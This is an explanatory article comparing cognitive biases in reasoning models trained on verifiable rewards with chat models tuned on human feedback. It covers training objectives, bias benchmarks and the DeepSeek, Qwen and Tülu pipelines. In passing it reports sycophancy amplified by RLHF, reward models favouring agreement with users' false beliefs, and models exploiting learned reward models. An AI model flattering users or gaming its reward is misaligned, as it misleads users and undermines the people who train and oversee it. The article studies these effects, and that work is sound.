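# Cognitive biases in reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, compared with chat models tuned on human feedback

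## Two kinds of reward and how cognitive biases are measured

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement in which an irrelevant feature of a question shifts the answer in a predictable direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in the 1970s. One of their best-known examples is anchoring, in which people who have just seen a number give estimates too close to it. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, show many of the same patterns.

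Language models may have picked up cognitive biases from the people who judged their answers. Developers turned raw text predictors into assistants partly by asking people which of two answers they preferred, then training the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, think it likely that human biases enter through both this feedback and the human-made text that models learn from. More recently, developers have also trained models on a reward that involves no opinion at the moment of grading, because a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Comparing the two kinds of model is one way to test whether human feedback is a source of bias. How useful the comparison is depends on how each reward works and what a bias score measures.

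### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, wrote two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stopped.

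The difference between those two models comes from post-training, which uses three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers token by token, which mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning trains the model on whole answers, using a signal about which of two is better. According to Lambert, this mainly changes style and improves ability to a lesser extent. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then raises performance on tasks where a program can check the result. "Reinforcement learning" here means that the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3* and ran the three stages in this order, though other developers reorder or skip some of them.

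This training produces two kinds of model. A chat model converses and follows instructions, usually after preference tuning, and answers without a long chain of reasoning. A reasoning model writes out such a chain before answering, usually as a result of RLVR. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes longer chains of thought as a result of running RLVR at scale and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the standard examples. The two kinds overlap, since some models have a setting that turns the reasoning on or off.

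### A reward fitted to people's choices

A rater, in what follows, is a person who compares or scores model answers for use in training. The rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. No developer can afford to consult a rater about every answer a model writes during training, so the developer fits a stand-in, a preference reward model, which assigns each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the choices:

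$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *y_w* is the answer the rater chose, *y_l* is the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the model (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Scores of 2 and 1 imply that raters would pick the first answer 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores. It has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters choose the answer that agrees with their own first guess seven times out of ten, whatever its merits, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of agreement. The reward model will then score agreeing answers higher, and a model trained on those scores could pick up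 the raters' bias.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to score well with the preference reward model, minus a penalty:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy, usually from just before this stage began. The KL divergence measures how far π_θ has drifted from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising hard against a proxy produces answers that score well without being good.

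Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. This makes little difference to where biases come from, because the model learns from the preferences either way.

### A reward from a checker

RLVR keeps the objective above and swaps out one term. In place of *r(x, y)* stands the output of a verifier:

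$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lambert and colleagues set the reward for a correct answer at 10 instead of 1, a value they took from pilot runs and did not tune further. Their verifiers covered about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. For the grade-school maths problems, the program extracted the last number in the answer and compared it with the known result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds a further type, running generated code against tests. He also mentions that where no reference answer exists, developers may let a language model judge correctness, which makes the reward a matter of opinion again.

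A preference score depends on the whole answer, including its length, its tone and whether it flatters the reader. A verifier's score is a single bit, so two solutions that reach the right number earn the same reward regardless of tone or confidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with eliminating the subjectivity of RLHF. That is fair for the grading step, but people may still have written the problems and tuned the starting model. Developers can also add the two rewards together, but when Lambert and colleagues tried this on grade-school maths, the verifier's reward alone worked better.

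### From eight scores to one update

A string of ones and zeros does not by itself tell a network how to change. The most common recipe for the conversion is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

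$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The quantity *A_i* is the advantage of answer *i*. Huang and colleagues use groups of eight answers (Shao and colleagues sampled 64). If the verifier accepts two of the eight and rejects six, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

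Every token in an answer then gets that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in the two accepted answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six rejected ones, with a cap on how much a single update can change them. This method is crude because a phrase that contributed nothing to the solution gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem, and only averaging over many groups separates the two.

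The size of an answer's advantage depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If *p* is the share of accepted answers, Mroueh shows that the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a rejected one. With six of eight answers right, the magnitudes above swap, giving +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, so the rarer outcome always has the larger effect per answer. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model can't learn from them, and the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out.

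Mroueh also shows that in an idealised version of this process, the best policy at each round gives every answer its probability under the frozen copy, multiplied by a factor that depends only on whether the verifier accepts it. Two accepted answers to the same problem therefore keep the same odds relative to each other, so on the training problems the reward neither strengthens nor weakens a habit that does not affect correctness. Real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on algebra can unintentionally change how a model answers a question about budgets, and theory does not settle whether a given bias will grow or shrink.

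GRPO is a training algorithm that can use scores from any source. Shao and colleagues first ran it with a learned reward model, while Tülu 3 paired its verifiers with PPO. A reader therefore can't tell from "GRPO" in a model's description whether its training involved human raters.

### Two prompts and one difference

To test a model for a cognitive bias, researchers write a pair of prompts that differ only in a feature irrelevant to the decision. The control prompt omits the feature or shows a neutral version of it, and the treatment prompt includes it. If the model's answers to the two prompts differ systematically, the feature influenced them.

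The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues is typical, and later studies draw their items from it. The team selected 30 biases from a chart of 188 by taking those the management literature mentions most often, then replacing a few that had no workable test or overlapped with another bias. They paired each bias with 200 managerial scenarios and made five tests for each pair, for a total of 30,000. People wrote the templates, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, filled in the details. A manual check of 300 tests found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

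In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control prompt, the model chooses one of 11 allocation levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is identical except for an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

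Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores such a pair by sampling each prompt ten times and computing

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where μ_T and μ_C are the mean option numbers chosen under treatment and control, *n* is the number of points on the scale, and *k* is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means movement in the direction typical of people. Suppose the ten control answers average option 5.0 (an allocation of 40%) and the ten treatment answers average option 6.6 (56%). People drift toward an anchor, and this one lies above the control answer, so *k* is +1 and *s* = (6.6 − 5.0)/10 = +0.16. The numbers are invented, but the size is realistic: Kraishan's average for anchoring, over seven models, was +0.163.

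The 87% figure may not be irrelevant here. A manager whose colleague asks about 87% might reasonably infer that a figure near that is under consideration, and it would then be sensible to adjust somewhat toward it. Kraishan appropriately treats the score only as a measure of how much the manipulation shifts the model's answer, not as a judgment of either answer alone.

### Sign and size

The magnitude |*s*| ignores the direction of the signed score *s*, so the averages of the two can differ widely. A model that scores +0.3 on one item and −0.3 on the next has an average signed score of zero and looks unbiased, but its average magnitude is 0.3 because the irrelevant feature shifted its answer both times. Across the 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested, the average signed score was 0.13 and the average magnitude was 0.36.

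The same distinction separates a bias that shrinks from one that reverses. A model that goes from +0.30 to +0.05 in training is much less affected by the irrelevant feature. One that goes from +0.30 to −0.30 is affected as much as before, but in the opposite direction. A study that reported only signed scores might mistake the second change for a large reduction in bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by comparing absolute magnitudes, so that a positive difference always means more bias. But magnitudes alone would show no change between +0.30 and −0.30, so a reader needs both the signed scores and the magnitudes.

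Noise inflates the average magnitude. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random. Its signed average was 0.00, as expected, but its average magnitude was 0.54, higher than that of any real model. They took one answer per prompt. Averaging ten answers, as Kraishan does, reduces the inflation considerably, though random picks on an 11-point scale would still produce an average magnitude of about 0.11. A small magnitude doesn't necessarily mean good judgement either. The lowest in the benchmark, 0.30, belonged to the smallest Llama model, which failed to settle on any option in a third of the tests.

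Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, even when the items are the same. The benchmark's own metric, in its most common form, divides the shift by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan's formula divides it by *n* − 1. On the 11-point scale, a move from option 5 to option 7 then scores 0.29 and a move from option 1 to option 3 scores 0.67, but Kraishan's formula gives 0.20 for both. *CogBias* (2026) instead counts the share of responses that show a bias. If a model values an item at 120 dollars, but at 350 dollars once the prompt mentions that similar items sell for 800, that counts as one biased response, and so would a move to 790. Comparisons between a reasoning model and a chat model are therefore safest within a single study, with one set of items and one formula.

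## What it would show if a bias persists, shrinks or reverses without a rater

Even when a chat model and a reasoning model take the same test in the same study, a difference in their scores does not show what caused it. According to the rater-transfer hypothesis, human feedback increases bias in three steps. First, raters' systematic biases tilt their choices between answers. Second, the preference reward model learns from those choices to give biased answers higher scores. Third, training against those scores makes the tuned model give biased answers more often. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same worry and lists human biases that could affect raters, including a tendency to favour whatever came first or last, acquiescence (a tendency to agree), risk aversion and a liking for longer answers.

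### From raters to the reward model

Random rater errors favour neither kind of answer, so they mostly add noise to the reward rather than bias it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes a weak but real preference, such as picking one answer in 75% of contexts, from choices that follow surface wording or the order of presentation. Choices driven by wording or order can bias a reward model because they err in the same direction each time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a single rater's judgements also shift with the conditions they work under.

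Raters may also fail to recognize their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu then randomly flipped labels in the training data of two reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved. With 10% wrong, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watches accuracy alone would probably miss a moderate number of bad labels. Neither experiment showed a rater's cognitive bias passing into a reward model, because the experimenter made the swaps and the label flips were random.

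Reward models have their own biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. All five favoured agreement with the user more than 24% of the time, when they should never have done so, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

That does not prove the raters were biased, because a reward model is built from a language model and keeps some of what that model learned from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variants of "Love", though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. These are differences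 of value rather than cognitive biases, but cognitive biases could also come from the underlying language model. Wu's experiment also suggests that raters need not be the source of a bias. Flipping half the labels left pure noise, but the reward model trained on them ranked answers partly by length.

### From the reward model to the tuned model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward makes a habit more common. Their case is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They start from the RLHF objective, reward minus β times the drift from a frozen copy. If the model could take on any probabilities at all, the best solution would be

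$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller β means stronger pressure. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity.)

Now take a prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let *p* be the share that agrees before training. Let *m_A* be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and *m_C* the average over the correcting ones. The change in the share of agreeing answers is

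$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_A - m_C)}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when *m_A* exceeds *m_C*. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes the rate of agreement only slightly when the model almost never agrees with a falsehood.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters pick the agreeing answer seven times out of ten, so its reward is 0.85 higher. Suppose also that the model agrees 30% of the time before training and that all answers of one kind earn the same reward. With β = 1, *m_A* is 7/3 times *m_C*, and agreement rises to 50%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 70%. If the model had started at 1% agreement, training with β = 1 would have raised it only to 2.3%.

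When rewards vary within each group, whether agreement grows depends on the pressure. Under weak pressure, it grows if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to rare, very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth gets 5. At β = 10 (weak pressure), agreement grows because agreeing answers have the higher average. At β = 1 (strong pressure), agreement falls because the correction with a reward of 5 gets most of the weight.

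Shapira and colleagues then trace the average reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create it. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward gap has the same sign as this average. The reward model can therefore favour correction on average even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. For example, if 80% of agreeing answers beat corrections 65% of the time, and the other 20% are so bad that they win only 5% of the time, raters choose agreement in 53% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09.

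To see how often the condition holds, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions with a user's mistaken view attached, and scored them with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then drew several answers per prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. So the formula predicts the direction well, but on most prompts these reward models favoured the corrections. The size of the tilt is also uncertain, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and the reward models may have responded partly to a difference in style.

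### Biased labels and how to discount them

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used simulated raters to test how biased preference labels affect a model tuned on them. They took the cognitive bias benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, left out stereotyping, and paired the least biased option for each item with the most biased one. They labelled the biased option as preferred three times out of four, fitted a reward model to the labels and used GRPO to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, against it. The model chose the least biased option 42.4% of the time before this training and about 1.7% of the time afterwards. Optimisation had amplified the bias in the labels, which still favoured the least biased option a quarter of the time. When the labels were evenly split, the trained model chose the least biased option 47.9% of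 the time, close to its rate before training.

The paper's main purpose is a remedy. A second language model estimates the probability *D* that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias, and the comparison then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Here θ is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10 (values chosen for illustration), a comparison with *D* = 0.2 keeps a weight of 0.95 and one with *D* = 0.8 drops to 0.05. The estimate concerns the chosen answer and not the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question still counts fully.

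With this weighting, the model trained on the same three-to-one labels chose the least biased option 67.6% of the time. The gain over fixed weighting depended on how accurately the judge recognised each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, and was at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing.

Biased preferences are therefore enough to produce a biased model, but real raters may not supply them. The training pairs also came from the same benchmark as the test, whereas real raters mostly compare ordinary answers to ordinary requests. A preference for confident essays would have to generalize to a very different task to cause anchoring in a budget decision.

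### The argument from contrast

If raters put a bias into chat models, a model whose reward came from a verifier should lack it. This inference needs four premises:

1. The verifiable reward carries no rater's preferences.
2. The compared models differ in nothing else that matters.
3. The test measures the same disposition in both models.
4. A bias made by raters needs a rater-based reward to appear.

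Given all four, a bias that persists without a rater clears the raters, and one that disappears convicts them.

### A clean reward on a model with a past

When a program computes the reward by comparing a number with a known result, almost none of a rater's preferences enter the reward. But the argument requires the model itself to be free of raters' preferences, and this kind of reward does not ensure that.

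The formula from Shapira and colleagues makes this precise, since nothing in it depends on where the reward comes from. Replace the reward with a verifier's 1 or 0, and let *a_B* and *a_N* be the shares of biased and unbiased answers that the verifier accepts. The difference that decides the direction of change becomes

$$m_B - m_N = (a_B - a_N)\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$$

The second bracket is always positive. A biased habit therefore grows if answers that show it pass more often than the others, shrinks if they pass less often, and stays the same if they pass equally often. Agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an algebra problem always fails the check, so training discourages it. Leaning towards an anchor in a budget decision never comes up in algebra, so a mathematics verifier puts no direct pressure on that bias. If the model inherited it from pretraining or an earlier round of preference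 tuning, it can survive.

In Mroueh's ideal case, accepted answers keep their relative odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which the starting model assigns five possible answers probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The verifier accepts the first three, and as β approaches zero their ideal probabilities become 20%, 44% and 36%. Suppose the third answer shows a bias.

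But real networks can't represent every distribution, and Dymetman argues that pressure for correctness then tends to concentrate them on a few accepted answers. In the same example, with β small enough, a distribution that puts 88% on the third answer and passes the check 98% of the time ranks above one that stays near the ideal but passes only 93% of the time. The biased answer could rise from 18% to 88%, or vanish if the network concentrated on another answer, even though the verifier neither favours nor penalises it. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that in small models pretrained from scratch, reinforcement learning similarly amplified one pattern from the pretraining mixture and suppressed the others.

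Some evidence suggests that a bias is more likely to persist. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports training an already tuned assistant model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for drift. The model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly moved, whereas with supervised fine-tuning even small gains in mathematics came with sharp losses elsewhere. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning drawing on answers the model already gives, so that it tends to find a solution near the starting point. This support is indirect, because the benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense and coding, not cognitive biases. But it suggests that preferences learned before RLVR could remain afterwards, so it matters what real training pipelines include.

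### Other differences between the models

A chat model and a reasoning model from different developers differ in pretraining text, size, SFT examples and much else, and these differences can outweigh the effect of the reward. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data and found that the pattern of biases depended more on the base model than on the data. They tested SFT, but not RLHF or RLVR.

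Comparing one model before and after its RLVR stage removes most but not all of these differences. The stage also involves much sampling and updating, which can change a model regardless of what is rewarded. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate even with random or incorrect rewards. A drop in bias across the stage might likewise be unrelated to which answers the verifier marked correct.

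*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) provides a good control by using three deliberately useless rewards. The first is 1 or 0 by coin flip, the second is given only for wrong answers, and the third is given for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. If anchoring shrank as much under the coin flip as under a real verifier, the cause would be the training process rather than what the verifier rewards.

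### Skill and time to think

A bias score may also shrink because the test no longer measures the same thing. Suppose a question gives a description and asks which is more probable, one event or that event together with a second. A model that knows the pair can't be more probable than either part will answer correctly, however likely the description makes the pair seem. Its bias score is zero because it can apply the rule, and it may still be biased on questions with no rule to apply, such as how much to spend on advertising.

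Thinking before answering also confounds the comparison, because a reasoning model may show less bias than a chat model due to the extra thinking rather than the difference in training. Switching the reasoning off in a model that allows it makes the comparison fairer, but the model then answers in a way that its RLVR training may not have covered.

Better reasoning can also raise a bias score if it leads the model to treat an anchor, such as the 87% figure, as a real hint.

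### Two routes to the same score

The remaining premise is that a bias caused by raters' rewards would not appear without them. It is false if another reward can produce the same bias in a different way.

In an invented example, a base model has a signed anchoring score of 0.10. RLHF adds 0.10, because raters like answers close to a number they have just read. RLVR, applied to the same base model instead, also adds 0.10, because school mathematics problems seldom contain an irrelevant number and the model learns to use every number it sees. Both finished models score 0.20, so by the contrast argument the raters contributed nothing, although they supplied half of the chat model's bias. The persistence of a bias without raters therefore does not rule out their influence, and the base model's score is needed to see that each reward added to the bias.

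The opposite error is also possible. If the base score is still 0.10, but the raters add nothing and skill at calculation lowers the reasoning model's score by 0.10, the chat model scores 0.10 and the reasoning model 0.00. Someone using this argument would then blame the raters for a bias that was there before they saw any answers.

Interpreting a reversal depends even more on the base model's score. Leaving out the raters' reward can only return a model to the score it would have had without them. If the base model scores +0.10 and the reasoning model scores −0.10, something else must have moved the score below zero, perhaps a habit of spotting trick questions and overcorrecting. But if the base model scores −0.10 and the raters' reward adds 0.20, the chat model scores +0.10, the reasoning model stays at −0.10, and the raters are responsible for the difference in sign.

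### What each origin predicts

The table gives the result to expect if a bias had only one origin. It applies when the compared models share a base model and any preference tuning comes before RLVR.

| Origin of the bias | Chat against reasoning model | Thinking off against on | Before against after the RLVR stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Similar, unless skill or thinking lowers the reasoning model's score | Similar, unless thinking lets the model work out the answer | No change if the bias never costs a correct answer; a fall if it does |
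| SFT examples | Different only if the two models learned from different examples | Similar, unless the examples of reasoning carry the bias or correct it | As for pretraining |
| Rater reward | Higher in the chat model, provided the reasoning model had no preference tuning | As for pretraining, in any model that had preference tuning | As for pretraining, since the bias is already there |
| Verifier reward | Higher in the reasoning model | Probably stronger with thinking on, because RLVR trains the model on answers that include the reasoning | A rise |

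If a bias grows during the RLVR stage by more than it does under a random reward, that is good evidence that the verifier's reward contributed to it. The same comparison provides almost no evidence about raters, because three of the four possible origins predict the same result. Rater reward predicts a distinctive result only when chat models are compared with reasoning models, and that is usually the comparison in which the models differ most in other ways.

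A direct test of the raters' effect would measure bias before and after preference tuning, as studies of successive checkpoints can do. Another would vary the raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. To test this, researchers could train two reward models on the same prompts and answers, one with the prompt writers' ratings and the other with strangers' ratings, so that only the raters differ.

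## How much human judgement remains in the training of reasoning models

The argument from contrast depends on a reasoning model trained without any influence from human raters, and developers' reports suggest that almost no finished model meets this condition. Human judgement can enter through pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning examples or a preference reward model. It can also enter indirectly, when a language model that people helped to tune judges the outputs.

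### A model with only checkers for a reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to training without human judgement. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it to find out whether reasoning could develop without human demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 16 sampled answers per question. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer passed a verifier's check and whether the reasoning was placed between a pair of tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

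The team did not use learned reward models in this training because models tend to find wrong or poor answers that these reward models score highly. People still chose the problems, and they left out mathematical proofs because these are hard to check automatically. These choices determine what the model practises, but they don't favour one correct answer over another.

Human raters' preferences could have reached R1-Zero through its base model. DeepSeek pretrained that model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but Guo and colleagues noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI tunes on human feedback. R1-Zero's training prompt template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, the setting in which such text would probably have the most influence.

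R1-Zero is still the obvious model to test for biases inherited from raters, but a brief search of preprints found no test of cognitive biases on it. One reason may be that it is awkward to work with. It sometimes mixes English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it satisfied only 46.6% of the prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, compared with 83.3% for the later DeepSeek-R1. A model that ignores the answer format can get a misleading bias score, as the smallest Llama did in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, would also be good subjects because they too go straight from a base model to reinforcement learning.

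### How preferences return in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 has the same base model as R1-Zero but went through four stages:

1. The team sampled reasoning from R1-Zero and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of it in a conversational style, a language model copied their style on further examples, and people checked the results. A few thousand of these examples went into a first round of SFT.
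2. A round of GRPO used the rule-based rewards, plus a bonus equal to the share of words in the intended language.
3. The resulting checkpoint generated about 600,000 reasoning samples with correct answers. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks, some of them from the SFT data of its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and used the whole set for a second round of SFT.
4. A second round of GRPO ran for 1,700 steps. The last 400 included general requests, which learned reward models scored for helpfulness and safety.

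Human taste shaped R1's reasoning from the first stage of training. The developers wanted the reasoning to read like first-person thought because users find that more engaging. R1 tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero writes "we" or avoids the pronoun. The team acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The helpfulness reward in the last stage came from a preference reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, all judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team averaged the verdicts and dropped pairs without a clear winner. They also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. These precautions address order and length biases like those of human raters, but not a tendency to agree with the user. The team trained the safety reward model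 on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

Even 400 steps of training with the preference reward seem to have had a large effect. During the second round of GRPO, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers. During the first round, which had no preference reward, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8 and the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The preference reward probably explains much of the difference, though general requests were also added in the same 400 steps. The team kept this phase short because longer training against the helpfulness model raised the reward while performance on programming problems fell.

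Both rounds of SFT for R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the final model learned from the checkpoint from the first round of GRPO only by imitating its answers. A bias in R1 could therefore have come from the base model, the rewritten examples, DeepSeek-V3's data, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts or the verifiers.

### Alibaba's chain of models

The preferences used to train Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came from people. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes four training stages for the largest models. Training began with SFT on reasoning written by an earlier model, QwQ-32B. Human annotators assessed the responses to problems that QwQ-32B kept getting wrong. GRPO followed on only 3,995 problems with verifiers, and then a second round of SFT added a mode that answers without thinking.

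The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with three types of reward. Rules scored answers that a program could check. A chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored some answers by comparing them with a reference answer. A reward model trained on human preference data scored responses to requests that had no reference answer. Since this stage came last, no later RLVR stage could remove a bias it introduced.

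Researchers often test Qwen3 because users can switch its thinking on and off. Both modes use the same weights, trained on the same rewards, so comparing them shows the effect of thinking but can't separate the effect of human raters from that of verifiers. The smaller versions, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plus one of 30 billion, skipped the four training stages and learned by imitating the larger models, which took a tenth of the computing time that the four stages would have needed.

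QwQ-32B was also trained on a mixed reward. According to VentureBeat, the first phase used an accuracy verifier for maths and a server that ran code, and the second used general reward models and rule-based verifiers. Alibaba lists alignment with human preferences among the gains but doesn't say whose judgements trained the reward models. QwQ-32B's reasoning then supplied Qwen3's first training examples, so Qwen3 could have picked up QwQ-32B's habits before it was trained on any preference reward of its own.

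Qwen2.5-Math shows that a reward can be learned without involving raters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, trained a reward model on 618,000 problems in English and Chinese, each with six answers. The label on each answer recorded only whether its final result was correct. They then combined the model's score, *r_m*, with the verifier's verdict, *r_v*, which is 1 or 0:

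$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

Correct answers always get a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one. But two correct answers that the reward model scores at 2 and −2 get rewards of 0.73 and 0.27, so training favours the first. In Mroueh's idealised RLVR, accepted answers keep their relative odds, whereas this reward changes them. Style can matter again if the reward model has learned to associate a certain style with correctness. Yang and colleagues built the reward model from their SFT model, so it could also have inherited biases from earlier training, as the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models did.

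Alibaba also trained its base models on a lot of text written by AI assistants. Yang and colleagues had two tuned models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, generate mathematical text for pretraining. For Qwen3, Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Reinforcement learning that starts from one of these base models skips preference tuning, but the model may have picked up some effects of an earlier assistant's tuning from the pretraining text.

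### Preference pairs without people

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, all from the Allen Institute, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. RLVR therefore starts from a model already tuned on preferences, but human raters may have contributed little to that tuning. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues compared answers from their SFT model with answers from other language models. Two of their preference datasets have "ultrafeedback" in their names, after a method in which a language model scores the answers.

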